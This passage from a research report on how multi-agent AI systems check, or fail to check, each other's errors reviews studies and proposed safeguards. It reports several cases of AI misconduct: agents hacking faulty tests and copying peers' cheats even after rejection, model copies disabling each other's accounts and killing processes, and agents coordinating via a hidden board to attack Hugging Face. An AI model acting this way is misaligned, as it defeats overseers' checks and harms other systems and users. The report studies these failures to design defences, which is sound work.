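The other test, a "hidden profile" task, required the opposite response to a lone voice. In an invented example, four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know three points in favour of candidate A, and each also knows a different point in favour of candidate B. Every agent starts out favouring A by three points to one, although the pooled evidence favours B by four to three. The group can choose correctly only if its members mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

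Mythos 5 groups chose the better option in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups based on the other models did so in 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance, because the facts all the agents shared favored the worse option. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it. The scores don't show whether the agents didn't mention their private facts or mentioned them but failed to persuade the others.

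Anthropic argues that making agents generally more or less trusting would fix one of these problems and worsen the other. A more suspicious agent discounts the lying scout but also the one colleague who knows something important, while a more trusting agent listens to both.

No fixed level of trust in dissenters solves this, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a lone dissenter is right in 40 cases out of 100 and the majority is right in the other 60. An agent that always rejects dissent is right 60 times, one that always accepts it is right 40 times, and one that accepts it at random half the time is right about 50 times. An agent that accepts 80% of the correct dissents and 30% of the mistaken ones is right 74 times, 32 from accepting correct dissents and 42 from rejecting mistaken ones. It does better because it can partly tell correct dissents from mistaken ones.

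Anthropic didn't directly measure the trade-off between resisting liars and listening to dissenters. To do that, it would have had to make one model more suspicious and run both tests again. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a better model can improve at both skills. Hussain and Nielbo provide stronger evidence for the trade-off, at least in open models, because their attempts to make models resist wrong peers also made the models less receptive to correct ones.

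Agents can also be too suspicious without being prompted to be. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the job of rewriting the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes. Every agent was following its instructions, so they had treated honest peers as adversaries. Copies of Mythos 5 agreed on a truce in 98% of their 120 runs, sometimes after locking other agents out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

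### AI reviewers of conference papers

Peer review of scientific papers is closer to a consensus protocol, because several reviewers judge the same item and may then read each other's opinions. Wei and colleagues (2026) had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences, as described in Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). They compared the reviews with those of the human reviewers and with the conferences' decisions.

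Together, the eight models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. Their combined ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as the combined ratings of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

Nine models then acted as adjudicators and decided whether to accept each paper. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. For example, all nine accepted one paper that the conference had rejected, but a majority rejected it after reading the human reviews.

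Whenever all nine adjudicators contradicted the conference, a user who consulted more than one of them would have received the same opinion from each. The adjudicators had all read the same reviews, so their agreement needn't come from anything the models have in common.

The comparison also favours the human reviews. The conference used those reviews to make its decisions, so an adjudicator that reads them sees much of the evidence behind the decision it is trying to match. AI reviews of equal quality would probably still lead to more contradictions, because they would raise different points. The main measure of missed weaknesses also doesn't credit the models for problems that only they noticed.

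### Why conference decisions are an imperfect standard

In 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two independent committees. According to *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), the committees reached different decisions on 23% of papers, and about half of the accepted list changed. These figures are consistent, because if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and they disagree on 23%, each accepts 11.5% that the other rejects, which is nearly half of its list.

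A perfect judge would therefore contradict a conference fairly often. Suppose each committee departs from the right decision on a share *e* of papers, independently of the other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

2e(1 − e) = 0.23

which gives an *e* of about 13%. If the six conferences in the study by Wei and colleagues were as inconsistent as NeurIPS, nine perfect adjudicators would all contradict them on about 13% of papers, slightly more than the 11.2% observed. This doesn't suggest that the AI adjudicators were right in those cases. It means that the 11.2% can't serve as an error rate, and that the more informative result is the difference between the two kinds of review, with the bias already described.

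Human reviewers also agree more after discussion without becoming more accurate. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) point out in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that the correlation between the two NeurIPS committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. If discussion had brought each committee's scores much closer to the papers' real merits, it should also have brought the two committees' scores closer to each other.

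Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated what happens when reviewers adjust their scores but learn nothing new. They built a statistical model of ratings at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and defined a paper's quality as the part of its ratings that reviewers share. They changed each simulated rating in the way real reviewers had changed similar ones after discussion. With the 2025 ratings, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Most changes raised low scores, so some papers moved up the list because a critic gave in.

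The simulation doesn't let authors answer criticisms or correct reviewers' mistakes, as real authors can, so actual discussions may do better. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that convergence among AI reviewers is peculiar to language models, or that it is evidence they have found the right answer.

A single AI review can be good even if a panel of AI reviewers misses some problems. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure the researchers could construct. It also cites two recent comparisons with opposite results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, while two editors of a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria. The quality of each review matters most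 to an author who wants feedback, but for a group that has to reach a decision, it also matters whether the reviewers miss the same things.

### Copying a cheat after its rejection

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether a group is safe once a reviewer has caught a peer's bad work. It used programming problems that no agent could solve honestly. One of the visible tests expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited special treatment of the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong value.

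Most of the 17 experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic label marked code that passed the visible tests as accepted. This check was faulty, since it accepted cheats and rejected correct programs. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

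Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the record, 59 (34%) went on to cheat, although it was labeled "rejected" in nearly every case.

It is unclear how much of that 34% came from seeing the cheat. Vaid describes no comparison group in this experiment that saw no cheat. In other experiments, where the record was empty or no cheats were in view, the same model's rate varied from 0% to 44%, depending largely on the instructions. One sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised the rate from 6% to 44%. The experiments that changed only the label are more convincing. Most agents still copied a cheat when the record marked it as rejected. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from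 96% to 68%.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which fits the large effect of the label. It may also show the agents a method that works, since they had found no honest way to pass the test. A rejection removes the permission but leaves the method in the record. Vaid didn't test whether deleting the rejected code from the record would stop the copying.

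Objections from honest teammates had more effect than a label, but it depended on where and when they appeared:

| Honest agent's objection | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
| Note in the record, cheat accepted | 96% | 93% |

When a chat warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated. In another experiment with unlabelled work, the number of cheating agents fell from 61 of 80 to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two warnings. The warnings named the faulty test and repeated the rule, which gave the other agents something to check.

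Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no submission had a label. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents kept quiet, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These results all come from one programming problem, however, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

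Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5, so how models rank may depend on the setting.

The experiments are better evidence about what agents do after detecting a cheat than about whether they detect it, because copying a cheat is different from failing to notice a mistake. The agents had the rule in their instructions, and some gave the earlier acceptance as their reason for breaking it. A consensus protocol that marks a bad answer as rejected but keeps showing it to everyone may still spread it.

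### Errors that deployed teams leave unreported

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined logs from several multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor specification or system design, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate verification. Peer errors can go unnoticed in the last two groups. An agent may ignore what a peer tells it or withhold something the peer needs, and a checking agent may stop too early, check only part of the work, or check it wrongly. One system, asked to write a chess program, checked that the code compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess.

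A taxonomy like this helps a designer see where a check failed, but it can't give a detection rate, because an error that a peer caught in time doesn't become a failure. Reports of real incidents have the same limitation, and they concern misconduct more than honest mistakes.

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026. The agents coordinated through a hidden message board and used methods that others had posted. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes an agent that wrote in its reasoning that its peers' participation was a reason to continue. When he wrote in August, there was no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others.

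Anderson cautions that the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they weren't a typical sample of potential whistleblowers. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models with weaker refusals. In a case study cited by Vaid, members of a research swarm did report a cheat to the group but had no means of stopping it.

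Sometimes an agent sees no error to report. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group used one Claude agent to split the work into harmless-looking tasks and other Claude agents to carry them out. An agent could judge its own task correctly and still contribute to the attack, because the harm was apparent only when the tasks were viewed together.

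## What makes peer checking more reliable?

Teams of agents often fail even though their own messages or tool results show that something has gone wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traced the original error in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error from the team's working state. The percentages are rough because a language model annotated the runs, but they suggest that a remedy has to make the group act on errors as well as notice them.

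Remedies tested so far add a dedicated checker, a record of each claim's source, evidence from outside the models, more specific warnings, more varied peers, or training in checking.

### Dedicated checkers

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025), Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of extra checking in teams with one faulty member. They introduced errors in two ways. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions so that it makes subtle mistakes. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and inserts mistakes into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences.

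The teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and wrote code, solved math problems, translated sentences and compared texts. On a scale of 0 to 100, the planted errors lowered the average score by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams (where one agent oversees others), 10.5 in flat teams (where all agents talk to one another) and 23.7 in chains.

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' advantage to a senior agent that sees several versions of the answer. If so, the duplicated work may matter more than the hierarchy. In both chains, the faulty agent was the one that wrote the code. In one of the hierarchical systems, it was one of two debaters, so a judge could side with the other. The study also tested only two systems of each structure.

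The researchers then added safeguards to a chain (Self-collaboration) and a flat team (Camel). The Challenger is an extra instruction that tells every agent to question the messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds. The table shows the percentage of 164 programming problems that each team solved.

| Team and planted errors | No safeguard | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
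|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, none | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Chain, AutoTransform | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Chain, AutoInject | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| Flat, none | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| Flat, AutoTransform | 32.5 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 48.7 |
| Flat, AutoInject | 29.3 | 40.2 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

Together, the two safeguards recovered up to 96.4% of the accuracy lost to faulty agents, although the study's abstract describes this figure as the share of errors recovered. It comes from the best of four cases, the chain under AutoTransform, where accuracy fell by 76.2 − 43.3 = 32.9 points and the safeguards restored 75.0 − 43.3 = 31.7 of them. The chain regained 93% of its loss under AutoInject, and the flat team regained only 55% and 59% in its two cases.

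The figure also doesn't show that the checkers found 96.4% of the mistakes, because an agent that ignored the faulty code and wrote its own program would have raised accuracy just as much. The researchers didn't test that alternative. Still, the safeguards did little harm when there were no planted errors, changing accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Their main drawback is the Inspector's extra work on every message.

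A checker that only reads text is also easy to mislead. In one case, agents noticed a bug in a program but accepted the same faulty code once it included a comment that the bug had been fixed. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six systems.

### Tracing claims to their source

A false claim can pass from agent to agent until the whole group treats it as settled. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, try to prevent this with software that intercepts messages between agents. It keeps a "lineage graph", which records each claim, its source, the claims that support or contradict it, and whether the system has confirmed it. Each message goes through four steps:

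1. **Split.** A language model breaks the message into single claims.
2. **Compare.** A smaller model compares each claim with those already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from them, rejects claims that contradict them, and marks the rest as uncertain.
3. **Verify.** The system looks for evidence on uncertain claims in a knowledge base, and a language model judges whether they are true. "Strict" mode verifies all uncertain claims, and "Balanced" mode only those from influential agents, such as the one that makes the final decision. "Speed" mode skips this step and forwards uncertain claims with a warning tag.
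4. **Block.** If a claim is false, the system returns the message to its author with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of attempts, it removes the claim and sends the rest.

Suppose a planner writes that a project's budget is $5,000, but the graph contains a confirmed budget of $3,000. The planner gets the message back, and the other agents never see the wrong figure.

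Xie and colleagues planted one false claim in each task and checked whether it affected the final output. The table compares their three modes with self-review, in which each agent checks its own message before sending it.

| Safeguard | Runs with an unaffected output | Runs with a usable, unaffected output | Tokens per usable output | Seconds per usable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
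| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The paper reports that the defence prevents final infection in at least 89% of runs. This figure is the average for Speed mode, which uses the fewest tokens, across three agent frameworks and three ways of presenting the false claim. In the worst combination of framework and presentation, Speed mode protected only 58.3% of runs, while Strict mode protected 85%. Strict mode uses nearly three times as many tokens as Speed mode and protects five percentage points more runs on average, so it makes most sense where an error would have serious consequences.

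Detecting false claims barely helped unless the system also blocked them. With blocking switched off, only 3.1% of runs had an unaffected output, compared with 2.2% without any defence, even though the system used about 35,000 tokens. This fits Vaid's finding that agents copied a cheat even after it was marked as rejected, if they could still see it.

The researchers built the knowledge base themselves, so the results show how well the defence works when reference facts are available. If the knowledge base doesn't cover a claim, even Strict mode can only forward it with a warning.

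### Evidence from outside the models

In Huang and colleagues' study, planted syntax errors had little effect on the chain because it ran its code through a compiler, which rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Across the six systems, logic errors did more damage. A compiler can't catch most logic errors, but a test that runs the program might.

Such checks avoid the limit Hu describes for filtering revisions because they add information the agents didn't have. If a program returns 48 where the specification requires 42, the agents learn that it is wrong even if they had all believed it was right. Such checks also help with voting, since counting votes alone can't exclude shared mistakes. Receiver-side scoring is still subject to the limit because the score comes from a model's own judgement. Hu recommends outside verifiers for this reason but leaves testing them in groups to future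 work.

Recent comparisons mostly favour outside checks over a model's unaided judgement. *OpenComputer* (2026) had people judge 120 attempts by agents to complete tasks in desktop software. A program that inspected the state of the software afterwards agreed with the human verdict on 113 attempts. A language-model judge that read the record of the agent's actions agreed on 95. The judge often had to spot tiny visual differences, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells. The program could read the cells directly, but someone has to write such a program for each kind of task.

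A more flexible option is to give the judge tools. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), judges that could use tools and interact with the task's environment scored an average of 0.13 higher on F1 than judges that could only read. They could look up a film's release date, for instance, instead of relying on memory. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains the difference by noting that a judge without tools assesses how correct an answer looks. But a judge with tools must still decide what to check and when it has enough evidence, so it can make mistakes that a fixed test wouldn't.

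A stricter method is to check work formally with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, however persuasive the text around it. *Lean4Agent* (2026) uses Lean to check the plans that agents follow and compares the results with GPT-5.5's verdicts. The two largely agreed on tasks that involved understanding papers. On software tasks, GPT-5.5's verdicts poorly matched both the formal check and the plans' actual performance. GPT-5.5 often missed information that passed between steps without being stated.

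An outside check is only as reliable as its specification. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question. The faulty test in Vaid's experiments and the simulator in Mahmud's benchmark both rejected correct work.

Some work has no such check. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) gives creative writing and in-depth research as examples of tasks without a verifiable measure of success. Parts of a research report can still be checked, such as whether its quotations are genuine, but whether the quotations support its conclusion is a matter of judgement.

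Giving agents evidence doesn't guarantee that they will use it. In the handoff experiment by Gong and colleagues, the receiving agents had all the evidence they needed and still abandoned correct answers. It is probably safer for the system to enforce a test result, for instance by refusing to merge code that fails, than to pass it to the agents as one more message.

### Naming the error

A warning helps more if it identifies the specific error. Gong and colleagues gave agents wrong messages from a peer and varied the warning that came with them. A general warning that the message might contain errors helped a little. Telling the agent which answer conflicted with which piece of evidence helped most, with statistically significant gains on both BIRD and LBMusique. Warning of an invented conflict didn't help, so the benefit came from the specific information rather than from extra caution.

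The researchers tested this remedy only with perfect knowledge of which messages were wrong. A real checker would also have to find the error, and models are less reliable at finding errors than at rejecting wrong answers. It would attach warnings to some correct messages too. A specific objection to a correct message could do more harm than a vague one, since wrong arguments written for a particular question are especially persuasive.

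Gong and colleagues tested other ways of handling flagged messages with a real detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the whole system's accuracy with each method when nothing else changed.

| Response to a flagged message | BIRD | LBMusique | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 53.9% | 74.2% |
| Prompt the agent to verify the answer | 40.7% | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Have the agent answer before reading the message | 43.3% | 55.8% | 75.9% |
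| Delete the message | 46.0% | 55.3% | 73.0% |
| Delete the message and use a model from another family | 49.3% | 61.4% | 76.9% |

General prompts to verify had almost no effect. Deleting messages helps only when the detector's precision is above the break-even point, which it was not on 2WikiMultihopQA. Also switching models gave the best result on all three benchmarks, raising accuracy by 9.3 points on BIRD and 7.5 on LBMusique. It is less clear whether the new model helped because it was different or because it was better.

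### Different models and mixed panels

Gong and colleagues tried eight replacement models on the 92 BIRD questions that the peer answered incorrectly. They again assumed perfect knowledge of which messages were incorrect. The gains are relative to GPT-4o-mini reading the incorrect message.

| Model answering without the message | Accuracy alone on all 150 questions | Gain on the 92 questions |
|---|---|---|
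| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 10.9 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.0% | 17.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.7% | 9.8 points |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 46.7% | 14.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.3% | 28.3 points |
| Qwen-Plus | 56.0% | 31.5 points |

GPT-4.1-mini, from the same company as GPT-4o-mini and about as accurate overall, gained 6.5 points more. DeepSeek-V3.2, from another company, gained slightly less than GPT-4o-mini. Across the eight replacements, accuracy alone explained 77% of the variation in gains. A stronger model therefore seems more useful than one from a different family.

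The choice of questions also favoured the replacements. GPT-4o-mini had written the wrong messages, so it had already failed once on every one of these questions. A different model with the same overall accuracy should do better on them, just as GPT-4o-mini should do better on questions the other model had failed. This is an advantage of using a second model, but only if something reveals that the first one was wrong.

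Agents are also less likely to abandon a right answer when their peers' answers vary. In Hu's experiments, agents made harmful revisions about 2.2 times as often when their peers all gave the same wrong answer as when the peers disagreed. Hu concludes that systems shouldn't create a false consensus. A designer could easily follow this advice by not presenting three copies of one model as three independent votes.

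Disagreement among peers is harmful when the majority is right. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, agents corrected fewer of their wrong answers when the panel was split than when all six peers were right. A split panel therefore makes agents harder to persuade whether their peers are right or wrong, and the benefit depends on how often the peers are wrong. Using different models doesn't guarantee varied answers, because accurate models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

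Hu also suggests having an agent state in advance what would justify changing its answer. In a small audit, this exposed some harmful revisions because the agent's reasons for the change didn't match what it had stated earlier. Hu describes the result as preliminary, and people haven't yet validated it.

### Training models to check

Training can greatly improve a weak checker. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to judge whether coding agents had completed their tasks, then tested it on more than 43,000 runs. Before training, the model recognised almost none of the failed runs, and 9.6% of its replies didn't contain a usable verdict. Training on examples brought its accuracy to 66%, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good verdicts, raised it to 78%. The test covered only coding.

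A model can get better at checking by training on other tasks. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained separate models on different kinds of task and had them judge their own attempts. The model trained to use tools over many steps was better at judging its reasoning than models trained on any other single kind of task. The paper suggests that long tasks force a model to keep checking its progress.

Judging the reasoning worked better than judging only the final answer for mathematics and code, but much worse for following instructions. In those tasks, the reasoning often included a plan, such as writing exactly three bullet points, that the agent didn't follow in the final text.

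Learning to check solutions can also improve a model's ability to solve problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training a model only to judge its own solutions made it better at producing them. This result is encouraging for groups whose members both answer and check, but neither study shows that a model trained on its own work becomes better at catching a peer's mistakes.

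A critic trained to help one model may be less useful to another. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* trained a critic alongside the model that revised its work in response. On open-ended tasks, the 8-billion-parameter critic led to better writing and research than an untrained critic with 120 billion parameters. The paper argues that a critique's value depends on whether the model receiving it can act on it, and the training adapted the critic as that model improved. A group that often changes its members would therefore need to test the critic with each new one.
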